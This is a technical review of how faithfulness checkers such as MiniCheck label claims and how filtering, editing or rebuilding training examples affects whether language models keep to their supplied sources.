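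### How MiniCheck makes its labels

Language models write sentences that may combine several facts, with the evidence scattered across a document. Ordinary entailment data contains few such cases. Large models handle them better, but checking one answer can take many calls. Tang and colleagues point out that a biography of 110–150 words in the FActScore data contains 26–41 facts, so checking each against five documents takes 130–205 calls. They trained a small checker, MiniCheck, on examples made by two methods, largely with GPT-4.

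The claim-to-document method starts with a claim that a person wrote, such as "The lighthouse is 31 metres tall and has had no keeper since 1984."

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into atomic facts, here the height and the absence of a keeper.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For the keeper these might be "Ewan Hale left the lighthouse in 1984" and "Hale was its last keeper".
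3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all of these sentences. The document and the claim form a supported pair.
4. GPT-4 writes another document with one sentence missing, say the one that calls Hale the last keeper. If GPT-4 confirms that the missing fact no longer follows from the other half of its pair and the remaining facts, the new document and the claim form an unsupported pair.
5. The program recombines the facts into smaller claims. The reduced document still supports "The lighthouse is 31 metres tall", so that pair gets the label "supported".

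The same document can thus support one claim but not another, and removing a single sentence from it can change a claim's label, so a model can't learn these labels from a claim's wording alone.

The document-to-claim method starts with a real document, to make the training texts more natural. A program cuts the document into three chunks, and GPT-4 summarises each in one sentence. Tang and colleagues assume that these summaries are faithful because the chunks are short. The program then deletes the sentences of a chunk one at a time and uses an automatic entailment check to decide which facts in the summary still have support. It also tests each summary against the other two chunks, which may support the same facts in different words.

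To check these labels, the three researchers annotated 40 pairs from each method without seeing the automatic labels, then settled their disagreements. Against the agreed answers, the automatic labels were 80% accurate for claim-to-document pairs and 78% for document-to-claim pairs, while the individual annotators averaged 85% and 88%. With 40 items, a score of 80% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 65% to 90%, and the five-point gap between the annotators and the automatic labels on claim-to-document pairs amounts to two items. The annotators' scores are also somewhat inflated, because the same three people produced the agreed answers. In an example typical of many of the disputes, a claim said that a couple married in Spean Bridge, while the document said only that they lived there after the wedding.

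Synthetic training data made MiniCheck more accurate even though roughly a fifth of the synthetic labels were wrong. The best version, with 770 million parameters, was trained on about 14,000 synthetic pairs and 21,000 pairs from an existing entailment data set. Its balanced accuracy over ten collections of human-labelled claims was 74.7%, against 75.3% for GPT-4, and running the whole test cost $0.24, compared with $107 for GPT-4. Without the synthetic pairs, accuracy fell to 59.9%. Tang and colleagues also tried a simpler method, asking GPT-4 directly for supporting and non-supporting documents or for summaries with errors inserted. Models trained on those examples did not learn to combine evidence in the intended way.

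A checker with a balanced accuracy of 75% still mislabels about a quarter of each class on average. Scores also vary widely between datasets. On answers to questions from specialists in 32 fields, MiniCheck scored 59.0% and GPT-4 scored 59.2%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

### Checkers since MiniCheck

Large-model judges have improved since then. The simplest kind is a general model prompted to judge whether a document supports a claim. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve such models with a newer, 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck, and *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested later models. The table gives selected results. Macro F1, the measure used in *Verifying the Verifiers*, gives each label a score that balances missed cases against false alarms, then averages the two scores.

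| Checker | Seo and colleagues, cleaned labels (macro F1) | Si and colleagues, average over 12 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 85.4, or 88.7 with nine worked examples in the prompt | 76.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86.0 | 82.6 |
| ClearCheck (small, trained) | 83.8 | – |
| MiniCheck-7B (small, trained) | 81.2 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | – | 84.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning | – | 76.8 |
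| GPT-4.1 | – | 83.0 |
| o3 | – | 82.1 |
| GPT-4o | – | 76.1 |

Si and colleagues also trained FaithLens, a checker with 8 billion parameters, which they report beats o3 and the newer GPT-5.2. It explains each verdict. Training rewarded correct verdicts and, separately, explanations that enabled an untrained 8-billion-parameter model to reach the right label. Such explanations could help a curator find the words to cut.

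The same model, o1, scores almost nine points lower in one column than in the other. The tests differ in several ways, including the quality of the human labels. Seo and colleagues searched 1,749 items from 14 benchmarks for cases where at least one of four large models disagreed with the human label and gave reasoning that three automated judges accepted. People then reviewed these 344 cases and found the original label wrong in 117, found the item ambiguous in 159, and upheld the original label in 68. MiniCheck-7B ranked second among nine checkers before the cleaning and fifth after it. The cleaned labels may lean towards the large models' views, because nobody reviewed the items on which all four models agreed with a wrong label. Seo and colleagues had also removed about 42% of the original statements as too unclear to verify, and a curator's data will contain many such statements.

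Small checkers have the most trouble with claims that require several steps of reasoning. On a benchmark of complex claims, some about financial tables, MiniCheck-7B scored 59.3 and o1 scored 75.1. Seo and colleagues trained ClearCheck on synthetic claims that each combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, which raised the score to 66.0.

Checkers also make more errors on unfamiliar material. In *AUTO-GDA*, Leemann, Petridis and colleagues (2024) found that small checkers trailed large models by about 20% on realistic RAG prompts. They had a large model write supported and unsupported claims about passages from the target collection, used a second checker to estimate how reliable each label was, and fine-tuned a small checker on the best examples. The fine-tuned checker performed about as well as large models, with roughly a tenth of the delay. For other languages, Alfano, Al Marjani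 and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators*, trained a 9-billion-parameter judge on those of its own verdicts that matched the labels intended when the examples were made. Its balanced accuracy averaged 78.5% over seven languages, compared with 76.1% for MiniCheck-7B and 80.0% for a general model eight times the judge's size.

### Too lenient on one test, too strict on another

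A checker's overall accuracy doesn't show whether it passes bad answers or rejects good ones. Thulke and colleagues tested their GPT-4o judge on 1,367 answers about climate policy that experts had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. The judge was right 86.7% of the time overall, but it correctly labelled 93.7% of the faithful answers and only 29.5% of the unfaithful ones. These figures imply that about 89% of the answers were faithful, so a checker that passed every answer would have been more accurate overall.

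The same judge was far too strict on Climate-FEVER, a set of climate claims paired with Wikipedia passages. It correctly labeled 99.7% of the unsupported pairs but only 20.6% of the supported ones. In one pair, the passage says that warming will cause many species to die out or move, most immediately in places such as the Arctic. The judge labeled a claim about polar bears heading for extinction as unsupported. That is defensible, since the passage never mentions polar bears, but the human label is "supported".

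The rule for combining verdicts probably explains much of the contrast. On the policy answers, Thulke and colleagues counted an answer as faithful if more than half of its claims had support, so a long answer with a few invented claims could easily pass. On Climate-FEVER, the judge labeled single claims. The expert labels were also noisy, and when Thulke and colleagues checked individual answers, they agreed with the judge more often than with the experts. A curator should measure both error rates on the same data and with the same rule that the filter will use.

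### What wrong labels do to a filtered set

As an illustration, take 10,000 answers of which 20% are unfaithful, and a checker that catches 80% of the unfaithful ones and wrongly rejects 10% of the rest. It lets through 400 of the 2,000 unfaithful answers and 7,200 of the 8,000 faithful ones. The filtered set has 7,600 answers, and 5.3% of them are unfaithful. In general, if u is the unfaithful share, s the share of those that the checker catches and f the share of faithful answers that it wrongly rejects, the unfaithful share after filtering is

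u(1 − s) / [u(1 − s) + (1 − u)(1 − f)].

The lower rows of the table apply the error rates from the two climate tests to the same 10,000 answers. These rows are also only illustrative, because the Climate-FEVER rates are for single claims.

| Checker | Answers kept | Unfaithful share of those kept | Faithful answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, wrongly rejects 10% | 7,600 | 5.3% | 800 |
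| Catches 29.5%, wrongly rejects 6.3% | 8,906 | 15.8% | 504 |
| Catches 99.7%, wrongly rejects 79.4% | 1,654 | 0.4% | 6,352 |

The lenient filter barely improves the data. The strict one cleans it almost completely but discards four-fifths of the good answers.

Filtering also becomes more wasteful as the data gets cleaner. If only 5% of the answers were unfaithful, the checker in the top row would reject 400 unfaithful answers and 950 faithful ones. The unfaithful answers that survive any filter contain the kinds of error that the checker can't detect, so running the same checker again won't remove them.

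### Why strict filters favour short answers

Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, independently of one another, and a curator keeps an answer only if all of its claims pass. A fully supported answer with 19 claims passes with probability 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%, while one with five claims passes 77% of the time. Nineteen is about the average number of claims in answers to open-ended prompts in the climate training data that Thulke and colleagues examined. The filtered set will therefore contain too many short answers, even if long and short answers were equally faithful at the start. Real errors tend to cluster, for instance on one badly written source, which would let more than 38% of long answers through, but the filter would still favor short answers.

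If the curator relaxes the rule to allow one rejected claim per answer, about 75% of the fully supported 19-claim answers pass. But so do about 40% of the answers with 18 supported claims and one invented claim, even when the checker correctly flags the invented one. Cutting only the rejected claims and keeping the rest of the answer avoids this tradeoff, but it also removes some supported claims.

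VeriScore's final score, by contrast, rewards length up to a point. If an answer has C claims, S of them supported, its precision is P = S/C and its recall is R = min(S/K, 1), where K is the median number of claims in answers of that type. The score is 2PR/(P + R), or zero if no claims are supported. With K = 6, an answer with three supported claims and no others has perfect precision but a recall of 0.5, so it scores 0.67. Selecting by this score would discourage very short answers, even when the question needed only three facts.

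### When one judge both selects and scores

Thulke and colleagues used a GPT-4o judge to measure how faithful different parts of the training data were, which showed them what to leave out. They then used the same judge to score the retrained model, whose share of supported claims rose from 30% to 57%. Any bias in the judge therefore affects both measurements. For example, if GPT-4o accepts claims more readily when they repeat the passage's wording, the data selected using its verdicts will contain more copied wording. The model trained on that data will copy more, and its score will rise even if it invents as much as before.

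Thulke and colleagues used the verdicts only to choose between a few large subsets, which limits the effect such a bias could have. The effect could be much larger if a judge accepted or rejected thousands of individual answers, and larger still if its score served as the reward in training.

The easiest remedy is to add a second metric. Thulke and colleagues rescored the models with LettuceDetect, a small classifier trained on *RAGTruth*'s human labels to mark unsupported words. The share of answers with nothing marked rose from 6% to 34%, so the improvement was probably not just a quirk of GPT-4o. More copying could still explain part of it, because almost any checker readily accepts copied text.

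Another option is a held-out judge, a model that played no part in selecting the data. Seo and colleagues took a similar approach in their benchmark and did not rank the four models that had helped find label errors. They still ranked o1, which comes from the same developer as two of those four and may share some of their tendencies. A judge from a different developer is safer, though it will often disagree with the model that selected the data for reasons unrelated to the training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1, for example, gave the same verdict on 85.3% of the clear items and 69.2% of the ambiguous ones.

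Human audits are the most direct check, and they can be small. If annotators examine 200 randomly chosen answers from a filtered set and find about 5% unfaithful, the true rate is probably between 2% and 8%. Annotators shouldn't see the judge's verdicts. They should also examine a sample of the rejected answers to estimate how much good data the filter threw away.

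## Does removing unfaithful examples make a model keep to its sources?

In most published experiments, a model trained without the unfaithful examples keeps closer to its source than one trained on the full data set. The improvement varies a lot in size, and few experiments removed only the unfaithful examples. The early experiments, from 2020 to 2022, used news summarisers and chatbots far weaker than current models, but they document well how unfaithful gold answers get into a data set.

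### Gold answers that went beyond the source

XSum, a data set from 2018, pairs 226,711 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Each summary is the journalist's opening sentence, and the source is the rest of the article, so any name or date that appeared only in the opening sentence is missing from the source.

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had three annotators mark unsupported words in the gold summaries of 500 articles. In 76.9% of the summaries, all three marked at least one of the same words. Of all the summaries, 73.1% added something absent from the article and 7.4% misrepresented something in it.

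Four models trained on XSum had unsupported content in 73–79% of their summaries, about the same rate as the gold summaries, which journalists wrote. The journalists' additions were presumably true (Maynez and colleagues assumed this without checking), but over 90% of the models' additions were false. One gold summary correctly dates a London mayoral election to 2016, a date missing from the article. For the same article, one of the models invented a "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith". The models seem to have learned to add background without having the journalists' knowledge. They also misrepresented the article in 17–20% of summaries, more than twice the rate in the gold summaries, so imitation can't explain all of their errors.

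Chatbot data was no better. In Wizard of Wikipedia, one crowd worker asks about a topic and another replies with the help of a short Wikipedia extract. For *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (2022), Dziri, Milton and colleagues had two linguists check 200 replies from Wizard of Wikipedia and 200 from each of two similar data sets. They then fine-tuned three models on each data set and had the linguists check the models' replies. The table gives the percentage of replies with unsupported content.

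| Replies from | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (the gold replies) | 62.0 | 66.5 | 63.9 |
| GPT-2 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 79.0 |
| DoHA | 68.5 | 72.5 | 78.0 |
| CTRL | 36.0 | 67.0 | 65.2 |

More than half of the unsupported gold replies shared opinions, feelings or personal experiences. Dziri and colleagues conclude that all the models except CTRL on Wizard of Wikipedia amplify the hallucinations in their data. With 200 replies per cell, a difference of less than about nine points could be due to chance, so the amplification is clear only for GPT-2 and for DoHA on TopicalChat.

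CTRL is a version of GPT-2 trained on tagged examples. The tags record, for instance, whether the source entails a reply and how many words the two share, and at test time the developers specify the tags they want. On Wizard of Wikipedia, CTRL's rate of unfaithful replies was less than half of GPT-2's, without any data being deleted. But 42% of CTRL's replies were faithful to the source and incoherent as conversation, mostly because they copied large chunks of the source.

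### Deleting by name, by entailment and by loss

Unlike those two studies, *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Nan, Nallapati and colleagues, 2021) changed the training data, using a simple filter. A program looks for each name in a gold summary in the article and deletes any summary sentence with an unmatched name. A partial match is enough, so "Obama" matches "Barack Obama". The program ignores dates and numbers because people write them in too many ways. XSum summaries have only one sentence, so an unmatched name removes the whole example. The filter shrank the XSum training set by about a third, from 203,540 examples to 135,155.

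Nan and colleagues fine-tuned BART, a pre-trained text model, five times on each version. The share of names in its summaries that also appear in the article rose from 93.6% to 98.2%. ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with the gold summary, fell only from 45.6 to 45.4.

The filter would pass a summary that names the right people but swaps who did what, and the metric would miss the same error. The test was also easy, because Nan and colleagues scored both models on articles whose gold summaries had passed the filter. Even for the model trained on unfiltered data, only 6.4% of names were unmatched on these articles. On the full test set, *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) reports that 42% of the entities in a standard summariser's output were missing from the article, though its matching rules may differ.

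An entailment classifier can catch more than missing names, but it rejects far more data. *mFACE* (2022) applied one to news summaries in 45 languages, and in all but three it accepted fewer than half of the reference summaries. Filtering cut the Scottish Gaelic training set from 1,313 examples to 557. Some of the rejections were probably mistakes, since these classifiers are less accurate on unfamiliar material. *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (Guo, Clavel and colleagues, 2022) filtered popular data sets with a combination of checkers and reports that models trained on the filtered data improved in nearly every aspect of quality.

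A third approach, loss truncation, needs no checker. During training it skips the examples that the model finds hardest to predict, on the theory that unsupported content is hard to predict. *Hallucinated but Factual!* reports that skipping 70% of the data on XSum only cut the share of entities missing from the article from 42.0% to 40.6%, and lowered ROUGE-1 by 2.4 points. A reference summary can also be hard to predict because it's well written, so this difficulty is weak evidence that something is unsupported.

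Deletion can also leave a summariser with less factual knowledge. The same paper traced many of the true additions in model summaries to similar articles in the XSum training set. Losing some of this knowledge is a drawback if the curator values correct background information, but not if they want summaries to stick strictly to the source.

### Editing the answers instead

Filtering works badly on conversations, because deleting a reply removes context for the next question. For *FaithDial*, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) therefore paid crowd workers to edit Wizard of Wikipedia. The workers replaced unsupported content with paraphrases of the source extract, which they weren't allowed to copy. Where the extract didn't answer the question, they had to say so in the reply and offer something relevant.

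In one conversation, a user who is afraid of sharks asks whether the other speaker surfs. The original reply begins "I absolutely love to surf". In the edited version, the speaker is a bot that can't surf and explains what surfers do. The worker also rewrote the user's next line, because it asked where the speaker likes to surf and no longer made sense.

The workers changed 28.1% of the user's lines and 84.7% of the replies, or 3.8 of the roughly 4.5 replies per conversation. Deleting those replies instead would have left hardly any conversation intact. In a check of 500 edited replies, 94.4% were faithful, compared with 20.9% of replies in the original data.

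Human raters then judged 200 replies from each of several versions of T5, another pre-trained model.

| Training data for T5 | Replies with unsupported content | Cooperativeness (1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.8% | 2.97 |
| Original, with loss truncation | 42.5% | 2.87 |
| Edited | 23.2% | 3.63 |

The edited set was only a third of the size of the original, so the gain didn't come from more data. It doesn't seem to have come from copying either, because the replies shared slightly fewer words with the extract than before. The improvement was much larger when measured by an automatic checker, from 46.5% to 4.3%. The human figures are easier to believe, because Dziri and colleagues had trained the checker to tell hallucinated originals from faithful replies, many of them edited, so its scores may partly reflect the edited style.

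After training on the edited data, T5 still made things up in 23.2% of its replies, about four times the 5.6% rate that remained in the data.

The improvement carried over to other conversation datasets. On TopicalChat, 41.0% of replies from T5 trained on the edited data had unsupported content, compared with 71.4% from T5 trained on TopicalChat's own examples. On CMU-DoG, the figures were 48.4% and 68.4%. On both datasets, the more faithful model's replies were a little less cooperative.

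The experiment didn't include a model trained on only the faithful fifth of the original replies. Loss truncation is the only form of deletion in the comparison, and it doesn't use the human labels. The editing also changed several things, including the tone and the speaker's pretence of being human. It's hard to say how much of the advantage over deletion came from keeping examples that would otherwise be deleted and how much from better writing.

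### The ClimateGPT experiment

The most informative recent test is by Thulke and colleagues, whose judge the previous section discussed. They worked with ClimateGPT, a version of Llama 2 trained further on climate texts and then fine-tuned on about 78,000 examples. Most of these examples are general instruction data, and the rest are climate-specific. Some of the climate examples are "grounded", meaning that they include passages in the part of the prompt that holds search results when people use the model.

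Closed-ended prompts include a text to summarise or extract from, while open-ended prompts ask a question without one. Thulke and colleagues first measured how many claims in the gold answers were supported by the accompanying text.

| Climate-specific subset | Examples | Claims per answer | Claims with support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior experts, grounded | 74 | 8.6 | 93% |
| Experts, grounded | 403 | 13.1 | 52% |
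| Non-experts, open-ended, no passages | 8,503 | 19.1 | – |
| Non-experts, closed-ended | 1,160 | 10.0 | 90% |
| Non-experts, open-ended, grounded | 2,368 | 19.0 | 43% |
| Non-experts, closed-ended, grounded | 1,024 | 9.6 | 91% |

The non-expert annotators who wrote the long answers in the 43% subset gave only the web addresses of their sources. ClimateGPT's developers later downloaded some of those pages, cut them into chunks and used a heuristic to pick the single most relevant chunk for each answer. They added up to four distractors, passages from other documents, so that the model would learn to cope with poor search results. One chunk can hardly support 19 claims that an annotator may have gathered from several pages, so many of the "unfaithful" answers may have been accurate and well researched, with most of their evidence missing from the prompt. The expert subset has a milder version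 of the same problem, because the experts supplied passages only for the crucial claims.

Fine-tuning on such examples rewards a model for writing mostly from memory even when its prompt contains passages, and ClimateGPT did this. Without passages, 25% of its claims agreed with those the search would have returned. With the passages in the prompt, 30% did. A version ten times larger also reached only 30%, so the problem wasn't a lack of capacity. Llama 2 Chat, which has the same base model as the smaller ClimateGPT but different post-training, went from 25% without passages to 48% with them.

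Thulke and colleagues then repeated the fine-tuning of the 7-billion-parameter model on four reduced data sets. They tested every version on 334 open-ended climate prompts with search results.

| General and other data (65,000) | Open-ended, no passages (8,503) | Closed-ended (1,160) | Grounded, non-expert (3,328) | Claims per answer | Claims with support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 21.1 | 30% |
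| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 19.2 | 57% |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | 18.9 | 49% |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | 20.1 | 58% |
| Yes | No | No | No | 20.4 | 53% |

The second row is the version they released as ClimateGPT Faithful+. They kept the open-ended data for this version because they expected that data to help in other ways. Removing about 4% of the examples nearly doubled the share of supported claims, and the answers barely got shorter.

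The gain also appears on a second task, 1,013 questions about climate policy documents with passages chosen by Climate Policy Radar, an organisation that catalogues such documents. Support rose from 44% to 58%, a 14-point gain, about half the size of the gain in the main test. On LettuceDetect, the second metric from the previous section, Faithful+ rose from 6% to 34%, still far below the 65% reached by Llama 3.1 Instruct, a newer general model of similar size.

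### Which removal did the work?

Support rose by 27 points when Thulke and colleagues removed the grounded non-expert examples. It rose by only 19 when they also removed the closed-ended examples, so the other 8 points depended on keeping the closed-ended data. The same comparison without open-ended data splits the gain into 23 and 5 points. Removal therefore accounts for roughly 70–80% of the gain, and keeping faithful closed-ended examples accounts for the rest. The split is approximate because no run kept the grounded data while dropping the closed-ended data.

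The last row shows this more simply, since a model trained on none of the non-expert climate data reached 53%. The grounded examples had been harming the model, and most of the improvement came from removing that harm.

It's less certain which grounded examples were harmful. The 43% subset seems a more likely cause than the 91% subset, but no run removed one without the other. The 91% figure may also mislead. In a closed-ended example, the user's prompt already contains the text to be summarised, so ClimateGPT's developers filled the passage slot with only distractors. The gold answer is faithful to the prompt, but the example rewards the model for ignoring the passage slot. Training on a thousand of these could plausibly make a model worse at using search results, even if the answers are faithful.

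Non-experts also wrote the open-ended answers without passages, which are just as long as those in the 43% subset. Removing the answers without passages changed support by only one point in one pair of runs and four in the other. Long answers written from general knowledge therefore seem to do little harm on their own, and the harm apparently comes from pairing them with passages that don't support them. Two more runs could test this, one removing only the 43% subset and the other keeping its answers but removing their passages.

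The smaller differences in the table could be noise. The reported computing time is 64 GPU-hours, and each run used four GPUs for about four hours. That is enough for four runs, so each reduced data set got only one. If the share of supported claims varies by about 30 points from answer to answer, a gap of less than four or five points between two models tested on 334 answers could be chance, even ignoring differences between training runs. The 27-point gain is far larger than that, the 8-point difference is probably real, and the 5-point difference is doubtful.

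All of the support figures come from the GPT-4o judge, which Thulke and colleagues say they did not systematically evaluate. Like LettuceDetect, the judge may reward copying, and their example gives some reason to worry that it does. Asked how ocean ecosystems support biodiversity, the original ClimateGPT wrote a readable answer about reefs and the deep sea in which 19% of the claims had support. Faithful+ scored 92%, but two sentences of its answer are about forests and tree plantations because one of the retrieved passages was. Thulke and colleagues didn't measure helpfulness, and they acknowledge that a less faithful answer can sometimes be more useful.

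Factuality improved when the prompt included search results, with the share of claims supported anywhere in the knowledge base rising from 61% for ClimateGPT to 69% for the retrained model, Faithful+. Without search results, the two models were about equal (59% and 57%), so the gain came from better use of the search results rather than more knowledge about the climate.

### Repairing the source

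If good answers became unfaithful because their evidence went missing, Thulke and colleagues suggest searching for the evidence and putting it back. If the search finds nothing, they suggest having a language model write a suitable passage.

Their own measurements give a rough idea of how much support the search would find. When ClimateGPT answered without passages, searching on the question found support for 25% of its claims, while searching on each claim separately found support for 59%. These are a model's answers rather than gold answers, but the results suggest that searching claim by claim could more than double the share of claims with support and still leave about two-fifths without any. Gold answers with known web addresses should do better, since the evidence is probably somewhere on those pages.

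Repairing unfaithful examples also has risks. Passages found by searching for each claim will fit the answer much better than those found by searching for the user's question. A model trained only on such closely matched passages may be poorly prepared for real search results, so some distractors would have to stay. A search for support also tends to miss contradicting evidence. If a language model writes a passage to support a false claim, the example will be faithful to its source but teach something untrue.

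Two papers from 2026 come close to this proposal but don't test it. *TriageRAG* (2026) trains models on questions that a program generated from medical, scientific and computing passages, so the right passage for each question is known from the start. One baseline keeps only the questions whose right passage appears in the top five search results, which retains 87% of the computing questions but only 48% of the medical ones. Another baseline samples from all the questions and, in 80% of cases, replaces one of the search results with the right passage. The answers taken from passages have at most eight words, which makes them far easier to repair than a 19-claim answer with sources scattered over several pages. *TriageRAG* also describes a different kind of repair, retraining the search engine on the questions where it failed.

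*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) edits the answers without changing the sources. A checker flagged 3,014 of the 7,926 claims in 916 answers. Deleting all the flagged claims left 62.0% of the total. Replacing them with text from the source, where a suitable match existed, kept 71.6%. When a model first tried to rewrite each flagged claim, with source text as the fallback, 79.3% remained. This last method saved a little under half of the claims that deletion would have lost, though a rewritten claim may no longer make the original point. The method works on finished answers, so a curator could also apply it to gold answers. It would take a training run to find out whether a model would learn more from the 79% than from the 62%.

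## How can examples be built so that the model must use the source?

A training example may not teach a model to use the source, even when the source fully supports the gold answer. Suppose a prompt contains an overview of Lionel Messi's career and asks which country he plays for. The passage supports the gold answer, "Argentina", so any checker would accept it. But most base models can recall "Argentina" without the passage, and SFT raises the answer's probability whether the model relies on the passage or on memory. Deleting unfaithful answers doesn't remove examples like this. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) argue that such examples gradually train a model to ignore its source.

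### Reliance on the source rises and then falls

Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B on general instruction data (Tülu, Alpaca and UltraChat) and tested the models every 50 training steps. The test prompts contradicted what the models had learned in pre-training. In one invented passage, the Afghan government moves the capital to Herat after an earthquake in 2030, and the model must then name the capital of Afghanistan. "Herat" counts as following the passage and "Kabul" as answering from memory. In another test, the model has to end a famous saying with the wrong word, as in "absence makes the heart grow heavy".

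When Llama 2 was trained on Tülu, the share of answers that followed the prompt rose from about 30% in the base model to 60%, then fell to about 35% by the end of training. The peak often came well before the end of the first pass through the data. Meanwhile, the average score on standard benchmarks, including SQuAD, a large set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, kept rising. A developer who watched only that average wouldn't have noticed the loss.

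To find the cause, they changed one thing at a time.

| Change | Did reliance still fall after its peak? |
|---|---|
| Tell the model at test time to answer from the input context only | Yes |
| Remove the 5% of Alpaca that names countries or capitals, then test on capitals | Yes |
| Train only on the 30% or so of Alpaca examples that include an input text | Yes |
| Train on SQuAD, whose passages contain every answer word for word | Yes |
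| Drop the 25% of Alpaca examples whose answers are most predictable without the input text | Barely |
| Do the same to SQuAD | No |

For the last two rows, they measured predictability by perplexity. They took away the input text, kept the question q, and computed

exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log P_θ(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, q))

for a gold answer with tokens y₁ to y_T. The result is low for the Messi question. It is high for a question about which instrument Emmy played, because only the passage says who Emmy is. Goyal and colleagues call examples of the Emmy kind "context-critical". Perplexity can also be low because the answer gives itself away. In a list of a country's top goalscorers, for instance, the first name makes the rest easy to predict even without the text that specifies the country.

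Removing a random 25% would have tested whether any smaller data set has the same effect. The run on 30% of Alpaca makes that unlikely, since it removed most of the data and reliance still fell. The filter has two drawbacks. The model trained on the reduced Alpaca scored lower on the standard benchmarks, and the filter needs data that stores the passage separately from the question, which many instruction data sets don't do.

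### Why the easy examples win in the end

Goyal and colleagues explain the rise and fall with a one-layer model that reads three tokens, such as "Bangkok, Thailand, capital". These are a context c, a subject s and a relation r. The model's score for a candidate answer a is

σ_c v_c(a) + σ_s v_s(a) + σ_r v_r(a),

where each σ is the attention that the model pays to a token and each v(a) is how strongly that token points to a. In a context-critical example, only the context points to the right answer. In a Messi-like example, the subject does too, and at the start of fine-tuning it does so more strongly than the context.

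At first, the model gets the context-critical examples badly wrong, so they dominate the training signal and raise σ_c, the attention to the context. Once the model has learned to use the context, most of the remaining signal comes from examples like the Messi one, where more attention to the subject reduces the error further, so σ_c falls. The proof covers two training steps under simplifying assumptions, so it shows that the mechanism is possible, but not that it operates in a full-sized model. Llama 2's attention to the context also rose and then fell during training on Alpaca, but the paper makes no causal claim about this pattern.

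The toy model also implies that a language model can memorize the answers during training, so that it no longer needs the source for examples that were once context-critical. By a second or third pass through the data, it may remember that Emmy played the violin. Curators who filter a data set only once, before training, may therefore need to limit the number of passes or add fresh examples.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, found a related loss when they compared the base versions of eight open models with the developers' own instruction-tuned versions. The models had to retrieve a sentence hidden in a long irrelevant text. Most of the tuned models made more errors than their base versions, but they made fewer when the prompt left out the markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's. Llama 2 13B Chat,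 for example, recalled 92.1% of the keywords with the markers and 95.8% without them. Evidently, the tuned models could still find the sentence, but the chat format made them less likely to do so.

They also blame examples that a model can answer from memory, but they keep those examples in the training data. They measure how much attention a tuned model gives the user's text while it produces each gold answer, and add a special token to the prompts with high scores. At test time, someone still has to decide when to add the token. With the token in the prompt, three models did better on tasks that depend on a supplied text and about as well as before on general ones.

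Lee, Yoon and colleagues report in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* that training with supplied text makes models attend to it more and stay closer to it. This is compatible with the SQuAD result because Lee, Yoon and colleagues compared models trained with and without such text, while Goyal and colleagues followed one model over time. A model's reliance on its source can fall well below its peak and still be greater than that of a model never trained with sources.

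### Writing new examples from a source

If a data set has too few source-based examples, a curator can generate more. For *Genie* (2024), Yehudai, Carmeli and colleagues gave Wikipedia passages to Falcon-40B, an open base model, and had it write a question and a long answer for each. They discarded badly formatted examples, answers that an entailment classifier rejected, and answers that a model trained on human preferences scored poorly.

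Annotators judged 100 examples from before the filtering and 100 from after it. The share of faithful answers rose from 53% to 76%, and the share of questions relevant to the passage rose from 67% to 92%. The remaining unfaithful answers were often unfaithful in subtle ways, and some of the information they added that wasn't in the passage turned out to be true. In a version built on cleaner passages, 88% of answers were faithful.

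Models trained on this data kept closer to their sources than models trained on human-written answers. After training on 10,000 examples, Flan-xl, a small instruction-tuned model, scored 74.9 for entailment on the test questions of ASQA, a set of carefully written long answers. Training on ASQA's own answers gave 55.7, and training on answers from Reddit gave 33.5. The classifier that computed these scores had also filtered the training data, so its biases may have inflated the first figure. A measure of word overlap with the source ranked the three in the same order, though it also rewards copying. Flan-xl without any of this training scored highest, at 88.7, with short answers taken almost verbatim from the source.

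*Genie*'s filters check that the passage supports the answer, but not that the model needs the passage to answer. Base models have generally been trained on Wikipedia, so they may be able to answer many of these examples without the passage, as with the Messi question. A curator could add the perplexity filter.

### Swapping the facts

In counterfactual substitution, a program replaces the answer in the passage with another name of the same type, and the new name becomes the gold answer. The model then needs the passage, because answering from memory would produce the wrong answer, or no answer if the model never knew the fact.

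In *Faithfulness-QA*, Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) built 99,094 such examples from SQuAD and TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with supporting documents. One question asks which city the actor David Soul comes from, and the original answer is Chicago.

1. A program that recognises names finds "Chicago" in the passage, labels it a place and matches it to the answer.
2. It draws another place at random from a bank of 76,953 names and dates, here "Amritsar". The replacement has to be between 0.3 and 3 times as long as the original.
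3. It replaces every "Chicago" in the passage, which now says that Soul was born in "Amritsar, Illinois".
4. The gold answer becomes "Amritsar".

The state is still Illinois, and the passage now mentions the "Amritsar White Sox", so a reader who knows baseball could work out that the original city was Chicago. A model might learn from such passages to copy whichever name looks out of place, which wouldn't help with a false document that is consistent throughout. The program also doesn't change pronouns. In another example, it replaces Saint Bernadette with "Kiyomori", and any later "she" in that passage would remain.

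A third published example is worse because it may train the model to contradict its source. The question is which island group uses the rufiyaa, and the new gold answer is "Sri Lanka", but the modified passage as printed still says that the rufiyaa is the currency of the Maldives. This may be a slip in the table, but the matching rule would allow the same error in the data. When a short answer matches a longer name that contains it, the program replaces only the longer name and may leave the short one elsewhere in the passage. None of the six automatic filters checks that the original answer is gone.

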